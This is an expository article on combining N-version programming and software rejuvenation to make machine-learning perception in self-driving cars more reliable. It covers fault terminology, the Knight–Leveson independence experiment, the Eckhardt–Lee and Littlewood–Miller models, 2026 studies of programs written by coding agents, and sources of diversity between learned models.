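# N-version programming and software rejuvenation for machine-learning perception systems

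## Perception systems and the two borrowed techniques

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car, drone or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The description lists such things as where the lane runs, where a pedestrian is standing and which sign is a speed limit. Other software, called the planner, uses this list to steer and brake. Neural networks trained on labelled examples now do most of the perception processing, and they are wrong often enough that engineers have looked for ways to build a dependable system from unreliable components. Two of these ways come from older research on fault-tolerant computing. N-version programming runs several different programs on the same task and compares their outputs. Software rejuvenation restarts a program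 from a clean copy, ideally before it has deteriorated enough to do harm.

### What the system takes in and gives out

A car approaches a junction with a stop sign at the roadside and a van standing ahead. Many times a second, its perception system takes in a new camera image, a cloud of lidar points and a set of radar echoes, and it should output an entry for the sign and another for the van. The sign's entry is a label from a fixed list of sign types, so two models either give the same label or they don't. The van's entry is a box with a position and a size. Two good models will draw slightly different boxes around the same van, so comparing them requires a rule for how closely the boxes must match. The car will fail to stop at the junction if the sign is mislabelled, and it will hit the van if the box is missing. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested both techniques together on similar tasks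 in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, using a real-world set of traffic signs for classification and a driving simulator for object detection.

Simpler methods can't replace machine-learning perception. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) considers an emergency brake that uses a simple rule to stop the car when a laser detects something solid ahead. The laser signal doesn't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should only slow a little, and a car that stops for everything is too cautious to be useful. The camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but nobody knows how to write a rule about pixels that does this. So engineers train a network on examples, which leaves them with no specification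 to check it against, little insight into why it gave a particular output, and no prospect of testing every image a road could produce. Networks also give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the confidence score is a poor way to detect errors.

The error rates are high by the standards of safety engineering. Ferreira and colleagues put the best classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at close to 91 per cent. They put the best detector on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in pictures, at about 63 per cent mean average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Both figures come from test images similar to the training images, which are easier to handle than unfamiliar ones. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) point out in *N-Version Programming for ML Components* that engineers usually count the reliability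 of hand-written software in nines (99.9 per cent, 99.99 per cent), whereas accuracies of 75 to 90 per cent are common among neural networks.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in fault-tolerant computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. It is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise.

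Suppose the car's model learned during training to label a badly faded stop sign as a yield sign. This is a dormant fault, and the car may carry it for years. When the car encounters such a sign, the fault becomes active and puts a wrong entry in the list, which is an error in the car's internal state. The error leads to a failure if the road is clear and the car drives on without stopping, but not if the van blocks the road and the car brakes for it. Many errors never lead to failures. In this vocabulary, fault tolerance means avoiding failures even though faults are present. It differs from preventing or removing faults, and it is appealing when removing every fault is unrealistic.

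The machine-learning literature uses "error" more loosely, for any wrong output of a model. Strictly, a wrong label is a failure of the model, which is a system in its own right, and is an error only from the standpoint of the whole car. The looser usage is convenient for comparing models. A model's error set is the set of inputs on which its output is wrong, and two models make a coincident error when both are wrong on the same input, whether or not they give the same wrong output. An output is wrong if it does not match what is on the street, since there is no specification to check it against. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, gives the example of a red light at an intersection, where any output that does not match the actual light counts as an error.

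### Where the causes sit

Errors in the list can come from the scene or the sensor data, what the model learned, the weights held in memory, or the software around the model.

Ferreira and colleagues sort the troublesome scenes into several kinds. Some contain an object for which the model has no category, so it cannot give a correct answer. An example is a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without a class for dogs. Others contain a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when all the training pictures date from summer. Fog, darkness and defective camera pixels degrade the image without changing what is in it. Adversarial inputs have been altered on purpose to make the model fail, for example by painting black lines on the road that the model takes for a lane. The stop sign at the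 junction might be half under snow, or it might carry a sticker that an attacker designed to fool the model. Ferreira and colleagues stress, however, that models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some quite ordinary ones wrong.

Errors on ordinary inputs suggest a problem with what the model learned. *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) notes that mislabelled, missing or duplicated training examples all raise the chance of misclassification. An attacker can also plant bad examples, which is known as poisoning. Training sets also contain few examples of rare conditions. The scene and the learned function usually cause a failure together. For example, a sticker on a stop sign causes a misclassification only if the model has a weakness that the sticker exploits. Avižienis and colleagues call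 an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage a vulnerability.

Even a well-trained model can go wrong if its stored weights change. A network has millions of weights, each stored on the car's computer as a short row of bits. High-energy particles occasionally flip a bit, which may have no effect or may wreck the output, depending on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Manufacturing defects can also leave bits permanently stuck at one value, and an attacker can flip bits by "rowhammer", accessing one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change.

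The software around the model includes the operating system, drivers, and the frameworks that run the network, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. Like any other software, it has bugs, some of which let intruders in. According to Wen and colleagues, an intruder could use known framework vulnerabilities to block the service, crash it by exhausting its memory, corrupt the classifier's memory so that it gives wrong labels, or take control of the machine that hosts it. They add that an intruder has good reason to keep the perception module running with false output, such as reports of an empty road, because a module that stops answering misses its deadline and reveals the intrusion.

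Machida (2025) makes a coarser distinction between mispredictions (the scene and the learned function) and software and hardware faults. This distinction is useful because each of the borrowed techniques was originally meant to address a narrower range of problems than the whole list.

### N-version programming

Hardware engineers have long used triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit run and a majority vote chooses the output. This suits parts that wear out, because the copies are unlikely to break at the same moment. It does not protect against programming mistakes, because three copies of one program all contain the same bug and give the same wrong output on any input that triggers it.

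Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed a way round this in 1977, and *N-version programming* (Chen and Avizienis, 1978) presented it as a route to reliable software operation. The procedure starts with one specification, which sets out what the program must do, the data formats, the points at which results are compared and what should happen when they differ. Two or more teams then each write a version of the program without talking to each other, preferably using different algorithms and programming languages. All the versions run together, and a component called the voter turns their outputs into one, or withholds an output (abstention) if too few of them agree.

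N-version programming rests on the conjecture that teams working independently will rarely make the same mistake. Engineers have used it in railway switching and flight control, but it has also been heavily criticized. Much of the criticism goes back to a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Gujarati and colleagues add two older complaints, that all the teams inherit any mistake in the shared specification and that writing a program several times costs too much for the benefit.

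### Software rejuvenation

The other technique, software rejuvenation, deals with software ageing. Programs that run for weeks without a break tend to get worse. They hold on to memory they no longer need, leave files locked, fragment their storage and accumulate rounding errors, until they slow down or hang. The remedy is to restart them.

Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, made restarting a systematic technique at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They defined rejuvenation as stopping an application gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server that must always be available, they proposed periodic restarts when it is least busy. For a long computation, they proposed restarting from a saved checkpoint, which makes the computation more likely to finish. Because the program does no work during a restart, they used a mathematical model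 to weigh that downtime against the downtime from crashes, and derived threshold conditions for when restarting is worthwhile. They also wrote a reusable Unix module and reported on its uses, which included a system that collected billing data for telephone service.

A restart can be proactive, happening on a schedule, or reactive, happening after the component has stopped responding. The distinction matters more for a perception module than it did for the billing system, because a compromised module may never stop responding, in which case only a scheduled restart would be triggered.

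### The move to learned perception

Around 2019 several groups began to apply N-version programming to neural networks. Fumio Machida at the University of Tsukuba described the analogy and its limits in his 2019 paper. As with an ordinary program, running the same learned model twice on the same input gains nothing. But a learned model is built from examples instead of a specification, so most of its mistakes originate in the training data and the learning algorithm. It is also sensitive to small changes in the input. Machida concluded from this sensitivity that a system can feed its models different data about the same scene (input diversity), as well as use different models on the same data (model diversity). Two cameras at slightly different angles give two images of the stop sign, and a model that misreads one may well read the other correctly.

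In the same year, *NV-DNN* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors included Hui Xu and Michael Lyu, proposed N-version programming for fault-tolerant deep networks. Gujarati and colleagues then addressed the old complaint that N-version programming is expensive. A second neural network mainly needs another training run with a different structure or different random choices, rather than the second team that a hand-written program needs. They considered systems with tens or even hundreds of versions, far more than anyone would have planned for hand-written code.

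Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023) added rejuvenation to the N-version approach in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*. They described a perception system with several models, a voter and a clock that triggers restarts. They estimated its reliability with a Petri net (a diagram of states and timed transitions) in which each module is healthy, compromised or non-functional. Wen and colleagues extended the work to fault-injection experiments and simulated driving.

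N-version programming and software rejuvenation compensate for each other's weaknesses. Voting masks a bad module only while most modules are good, and bit flips or a patient attacker can corrupt modules one at a time until the good ones are no longer a majority. Scheduled restarts restore the corrupted modules. A module cannot process sensor data while it restarts, so the remaining versions must keep processing it. A car with only one model would drive without perception during the restart.

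Spelled out, the case for the combination needs four premises:

1. The versions err on sufficiently different inputs. When one model takes the faded stop sign for a yield sign, most of the others must still get it right.
2. The system can turn disagreement into a safe output. Under the rules of Wen and colleagues, when only two modules are running and they disagree, the voter skips the decision and waits for the next round. Such a rule normally comes with a cap on consecutive skips, because a car moving towards a junction can't wait for long.
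3. The damage that a restart targets is temporary and removable. It must sit in the running copy of the module and be absent from the stored copy that replaces it, as when reloading the weights from protected memory undoes a flipped bit.
4. The voter and the restart mechanism are themselves sound. Mendonça and colleagues leave failures of either out of their model "for the sake of simplicity". Wen and colleagues make the same assumption and defend it on the ground that both components are simple enough to run in hardware or inside a formally verified hypervisor, a small layer of software that keeps the programs on a machine apart.

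## Why separately written programs do not fail independently

N-version programming relies on separate teams to produce versions that err on different inputs. People use "independent" to describe both the teams' separate work and the versions' failures, which makes the step from one to the other look smaller than it is.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Teams are organisationally independent if they work without contact. Standards for checking software mostly rely on this kind of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of IEEE 1012, under which a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer.

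Two versions of a program fail independently, in the statistical sense, if the chance that both are wrong on an input equals the product of their separate chances of being wrong. For example, if each version fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Knowing that one has failed on an input then doesn't change the probability that the other has failed on it too.

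A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that the uncertainty lies in which input comes next. A program's failure probability is the chance that the next input falls in its error set, the fixed set of inputs on which it fails. Two programs fail together when the input falls where their error sets overlap. They fail independently only if the probability of this overlap, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. Programs whose error sets don't overlap do better than independence, because they never fail together. Two programs can also be close to independent in one environment and far from it in another, if the inputs they both get wrong are common in one and rare in the other.

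This definition does not refer to communication between the teams. Keeping teams apart removes one way for two programs to acquire the same weakness, but the teams may still use the same textbook, misread the same sentence of the specification or make mistakes at the same difficult step.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, which earlier experiments had either assumed or not been designed to measure. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane, evaluates fifteen geometric conditions (for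 example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and gave them fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. These were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values per input with those of a reference program. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure. If a real radar met one unusual event every ten minutes, a million such inputs would represent about twenty years of service.

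Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Judging by the programs' individual failure counts, independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

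How often two programs failed together varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although it failed on only 936 inputs in total. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share less than one failure. Another pair, also from different universities, failed nearly independently, with 15 shared failures compared with about 11 expected.

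Some of the shared failures came from simple oversights. One condition requires the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by measuring the angle formed at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Roughly half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

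They concluded that multiplying failure rates can produce a reliability figure that is much too optimistic. They cautioned that the result held for this one application and might not extend to others, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

### The dispute with Avižienis's school

Algirdas Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes each objection before answering it.

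Much of the criticism concerned quality. Avižienis described the work as casual programming by classroom programmers, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, which was lower than any failure rate published for the experiments at UCLA, Avižienis's university. The critics also cited a later UCLA study of six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. This is weaker evidence of independent failure than it seems, because a voter compares only outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA versions for failure independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms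 and data structures in detail, which left the teams less room to differ.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if the wrong outputs all differed. Joseph held that it fails only if the wrong outputs agree, since otherwise the voter can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that, by that definition, a program could be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. That is a fair reply for a system that must keep running, but their own 1986 paper describes systems for which detecting the disagreement is enough. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnects when its two programs differ for too long, and backup procedures take over. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red. How much harm a coincident error does depends on whether the system has something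 safe to do when its versions disagree.

A NASA-led group that included Kelly ran the same kind of test on 20 versions from four universities, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA. It also found that the failures were not independent, which went against the critics on that narrow question. A better process might still reduce the dependence, but no one had tested this by comparing processes on the same application.

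### Unequal difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why dependent failures should be expected even if every team works in complete isolation.

Suppose every programmer who might write a program to some specification did so. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion whose program fails on x. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on x, so it measures how difficult the input is. The average of θ over the inputs that arise in use is p, the failure probability of an average version.

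Now choose two versions at random, with neither choice influencing the other. For a fixed input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − p², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

If versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p² alone. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Two randomly chosen versions therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, which is hardly ever true of a real task. The derivation doesn't assume that the teams talked to each other, used the same textbook or worked from an ambiguous specification, although any of these could make a particular input difficult. If one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is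 more likely to fail too.

Suppose that out of a million inputs 10,000 are hard, with θ = 0.3, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. For a single input, a majority of three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. The expected numbers of failures are:

| Inputs | Number | θ | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,160 |
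| Easy | 990,000 | 0.001 | 990 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 3,990 | 901 | 2,163 |
| All, if failures were independent | 1,000,000 | | 3,990 | 16 | 48 |

The hard inputs make up one per cent of all inputs, but they cause three quarters of a single version's failures and practically all coincident failures. A version fails on 0.4 per cent of all inputs, but on 23 per cent of those on which another version has failed. Voting removes nearly all the failures on easy inputs and fewer than a third of those on hard inputs. Overall, it cuts failures by a little under half. If the versions failed independently, it would cut them by almost 99 per cent.

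Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If a single version fails on an input with probability θ = 0.6, a majority of three fails with probability 0.648, and adding more versions brings that probability closer to 1.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that a population of programmers might produce. A particular pair may do much better or worse, as the pairs in the 1986 experiment did. A designer can use the formula to form an expectation before commissioning the programs, but must measure how far their error sets overlap once they exist. Nobody can observe θ directly, but Knight and Leveson had one indication that it varies as the model assumes. When they asked their students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

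### What two different methods could achieve

In the Eckhardt–Lee model both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that come from deliberately different development methods. The methods might use different languages, algorithms or testing techniques. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, with averages p₁ and p₂. The same reasoning gives

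P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood derived the same possibility for hardware that operates in varying conditions in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. An example would be a part that tends to fail in heat paired with one that tends to fail in cold.

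The worked example shows how demanding the condition is. If each method again has 10,000 hard inputs but the two share none, both versions fail on about 7 inputs in a million, compared with 16 if their failures were independent. If the methods share just 100 hard inputs, the pair is exactly as good as an independent pair. If they share half, both versions fail on about 454 inputs in a million. The pair beats independence only if the methods share fewer hard inputs than they would by chance.

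So the difficulty must come from the method and not from the task. The hope behind the approach, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that what is difficult for one methodology may be easy for another. Some difficulties do come from the method, such as a rounding problem that affects only one way of computing an angle. Others come from the task, such as a boundary case that everyone overlooks or an input that carries too little information for any method. Ghanem describes the unfavourable case, in which a common underlying difficulty makes both θ₁ and θ₂ go up and the covariance cannot be negative.

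Using different methods also has a smaller benefit that does not depend on such luck. Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, E[θ₁θ₂] is at most the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. Taking one version from each method is therefore never worse, on average, than choosing one method by coin toss and taking both versions from it. It can still be worse than taking both versions from the better method, if the developer knows which one that is.

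### Hatton's reply

Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that redundancy can be worth having even when failures are dependent. The 1986 programs support him. Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for a single version and about 40 for a three-version system, so voting reduced failures by a factor of nearly 18. Had the versions failed independently, their individual failure counts would have implied a rate of about one per million. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the three-version system's failure rate by a factor of around 40.

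Three versions cost about three times as much as one, so whether that justifies the expense depends on what the same money could achieve through testing or formally verifying a single program. Knight and Leveson complained that only one of the university experiments, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, had compared N-version programming with such alternatives. The factor of 18 may also shrink as programs get better. Knight and Leveson's original paper suggested that ordinary testing tends to catch the faults peculiar to one program and miss those that several programs share. Shimeall and Leveson later found, with eight versions, that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. If this holds generally, voting will remove a smaller share of the remaining failures as the individual versions improve.

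Engineers also have to measure the benefit before they can rely on it. Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

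### Coding agents as the programmers

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try producing many versions from one specification. Two 2026 studies examined whether programs produced this way fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It kept the original specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Twenty-seven of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

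That ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, and one very bad program accounts for much of the difference. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and by itself it raises the number of coincidences expected by chance from about 30 to 115. Dependence among the other programs was extreme. In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in most of these pairs they came from different agent systems.

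The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one seems to be the programmers' mistake. They also found an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle, but it mattered much less.

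They then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been about 0.3. Some 68 per cent of the groups never failed, and nearly all the others failed on the same 419 inputs. This pattern would appear if about 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same set of inputs. When two of those programs are in a group, the third program cannot correct the vote on those inputs. Much of the measured gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, since without it a single program averages only about 173 failures per million inputs.

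In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems instead of a single specification. They had twelve models write programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The figure rose to 72 per cent on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

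They counted a program or voting group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of the gain that independence would have given, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When all the versions came from the same model, these figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped. These results give some support to Littlewood and Miller's idea and suggest that the choice of model is the difference in method that matters most, although even the mixed groups stayed well short of independence.

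A percentage of this kind can make a system look better than it is, because a safety case depends on how many failures remain. By a similar measure, applied to failure counts, the 1986 programs achieved about 94 per cent of the reduction that independence would have allowed, but the remaining failures were still about 40 times as many as independence would have predicted.

Nogueira and colleagues note that their baseline treats all tests in a category as equally difficult, although real tests vary. On Eckhardt and Lee's account, this variation is less a flaw in the measurement than the source of the dependence. They also left out the largest commercial models, which is a more serious limit because the stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures. The least correlated pair of models achieved 59 per cent of the available gain with three versions and 69 per cent with five. But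 the most reliable pair had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98.

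## What makes two learned models different versions

Learned models have no common specification, but they often share other things, any of which can make them wrong on the same input. Two traffic-sign classifiers from different companies may have learned from the same photographs, labelled by the same annotators, and may run in the same framework. Both may also have started from the same backbone, a network that someone else had already trained on a large general collection of images.

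Labels can cause models to share errors that testing doesn't reveal. If annotators labelled badly faded stop signs as yield signs, models trained on those labels tend to learn the mistake. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the models' wrong outputs match the wrong labels and count as correct. By contrast, an isolated mistake in the test labels makes two models that read the sign correctly both count as wrong, so their errors appear to overlap more than they do.

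How different two models are depends on the cause of error being considered, so calling them "different versions" means little without specifying which causes of error they don't share. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a disagreement between two identical networks reveals only a random hardware error, such as a flipped bit, whereas using different networks reduces the scope for systematic errors but often requires a more complicated voter.

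### Versions and ensembles

Machine-learning engineers already combine models in ensembles, usually by averaging their scores. Wen and colleagues distinguish ensemble learning from N-version systems by purpose. Ensemble learning combines several learners to build a better model, whereas an N-version system takes finished models as black boxes and works with their outputs. An N-version system also uses disagreement between its versions, for example to abstain, while averaging hides that disagreement from the rest of the system. Each version should be good enough to use alone, but an ensemble can work with weak members.

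A random forest consists of many decision trees that learn from random samples of the data and vote on the output. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, treats the whole forest as one version because the differences among its trees already serve to make that one model accurate.

The same networks can serve either purpose, so the two are easy to confuse. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) counts networks as different versions even if they differ only in their training subset or starting weights, as in deep ensembles. It describes deep ensembles as combining models "that make independent errors", but separate training doesn't guarantee this, just as separate programming didn't for conventional N-version software.

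### Seven sources of difference

The smallest difference between two versions is the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Networks trained with different seeds therefore have different weights, even when the images, labels and code are the same.

A different architecture changes how the network can combine pixels. Machida trained three small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A network with one convolutional layer, which scans the image with small filters, misread 109 digits. A larger network with two such layers misread 89, and a network with none misread 155. The three networks had 29 misread digits in common. In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida (2024) combined a transformer,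 which relates every part of an image to every other part, with other kinds of models.

Training two models on different data can keep them from sharing the same gaps and labelling mistakes, provided the data come from different sources. Two random halves of one collection have the same annotators, and if the collection lacks winter scenes, so will both halves. Machida notes that engineers normally use all their data to train the single best model they can. If they divide the data between versions, each version has less to learn from.

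The training objective is the score that training tries to improve. Machida trained his networks to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. He also trained a support vector machine, an older method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes. The support vector machine misread 296 digits, including 73 of the 109 that the first network misread. The two methods differ in more than their objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. An engineer could keep the architecture fixed and penalise missed pedestrians heavily in one detector and false alarms heavily in another. This would change the balance between the two kinds of error, but it wouldn't make pedestrians in the dark easier to detect.

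An engineer can also keep the same model and vary its input. Machida shifted each digit by two pixels, rotated it by 20 degrees or added noise, and gave the altered image to the same network. Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* recommends this as much cheaper than building several models. It uses the digit 0 as an example, where one network misread only one of 980 zeros on every input it received, while three different kinds of model all misread two. But across all ten digits, one network misread 43 images in all four forms, while the three kinds of model all misread 29. Such counts also make systems with many versions look better, because adding a version, even a poor one, may lower the number of images that all versions misread but cannot raise it.

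Altering the input can do little to correct a model's errors. In Machida's test on Belgian traffic signs, the network misread three of 45 stop signs, and it misread the same three after every alteration. Rotating the images raised the number of misread stop signs to 31. A network without convolutional layers read all 45 correctly, although it made nearly twice as many errors as the first network over the whole set of signs. Forty-five images are too few to settle which method is better for stop signs, but they show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether one model can correct another.

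A separate sensor supplies information that altering the first image can't create. A second camera may capture a sign that a lamp post hides from the first. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, and it needs its own model and training set because a camera network can't process lidar data. Some companies build driving systems around this kind of separation.

Changing the software framework does not change the learned function. The same weights should give nearly the same outputs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a large difference points to a bug in one of them. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) describes CRADLE, a testing tool that runs one model on several backends to find such bugs. The paper also reports faults outside the frameworks, in the code that prepares text for a language model. In a perception system, models could similarly share faults in the code that crops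 and rescales camera images. The three networks that Wen and colleagues tested all used PyTorch, so a single framework vulnerability of the kind they warn about could be present in all three.

### Three borderline cases

Two copies of a network trained from different seeds differ in accidents of training, which may decide how each copy classifies a borderline image, but they hardly differ in labels, gaps in the data or framework bugs. This case closely fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, with the difficulty θ(x) being the chance that a newly trained copy misclassifies image x. θ was unobservable for human programmers, but an engineer can estimate it for a network by training fifty copies and counting how many misclassify each image. The more θ varies from image to image, the more often an average pair of copies will fail together than if their failures were independent.

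It is harder to say whether two detectors fine-tuned from one backbone are different versions. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. If it changes the backbone's weights, the detectors end up with separate weights and may lose some of the weaknesses they inherited. If the engineer freezes the backbone, both detectors depend on the same internal description of the image, and neither can tell a cyclist from a signpost when that description doesn't separate them. If the system also runs a single copy of the frozen backbone for both detectors, one flipped bit in that copy can corrupt both outputs. The driving experiments that Machida described in a 2025 talk used three sizes of one detector family, YOLOv5, which have separate weights but a common design.

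One network fed by two cameras is a single version with input diversity, but Machida groups it with two-version architectures because the system compares two outputs. The second camera can help when there is glare on one lens or one view is obstructed, but not when the network has learned the wrong label for a kind of sign, because it will then make the same mistake with a clear view from either camera.

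### Machida's two-version model

Machida's model describes these choices with two probabilities. Let f₁ and f₂ be the error rates of models 1 and 2, and let E₁ and E₂ be their error sets. The overlap between the models is

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁|,

where the bars mean the number of inputs in a set. This is the share of model 1's errors that model 2 also makes. Machida takes model 1 to be the more accurate one, so he divides by the smaller error set.

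The second probability, β, is the chance that model 1 is wrong on a second input from the same scene, given that it is wrong on the first. β would equal f₁ if the inputs were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. In *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System*, Wen and Machida (2022) later gave each pair of inputs its own β, since some pairs are more alike than others.

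A two-version system fails, in this model, only when both outputs are wrong. Its failure probability depends on the design:

- One model with two inputs: βf₁
- Two models with one input: αf₁
- Two models with two inputs: [βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)] × f₁

In the last formula, model 1 is wrong on the first input with probability f₁. Given that error, model 1 would also have misclassified the second input with probability β, in which case model 2 errs with probability α. Otherwise, model 1 would have classified the second input correctly. Model 2 errs on such inputs at the rate (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁), which is the share of all inputs that only model 2 gets wrong divided by the share that model 1 gets right.

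In Machida's numerical example, each model is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs. With β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, one model with two inputs fails 8 per cent of the time and two models with one input fail 10 per cent of the time. Using both kinds of diversity reduces this to 5.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under independence. (The shorter expression that ends Machida's derivation would give 6 per cent, because it leaves out two factors.)

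Algebra shows that a second input helps a pair of models when β is below 1 and α exceeds f₂. The condition on α means that the models share more errors than independent models would, as they usually do. University of Tsukuba's *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, a summary of Machida's later journal article, accordingly calls using both kinds of diversity the most stable method "under generally assumed situations".

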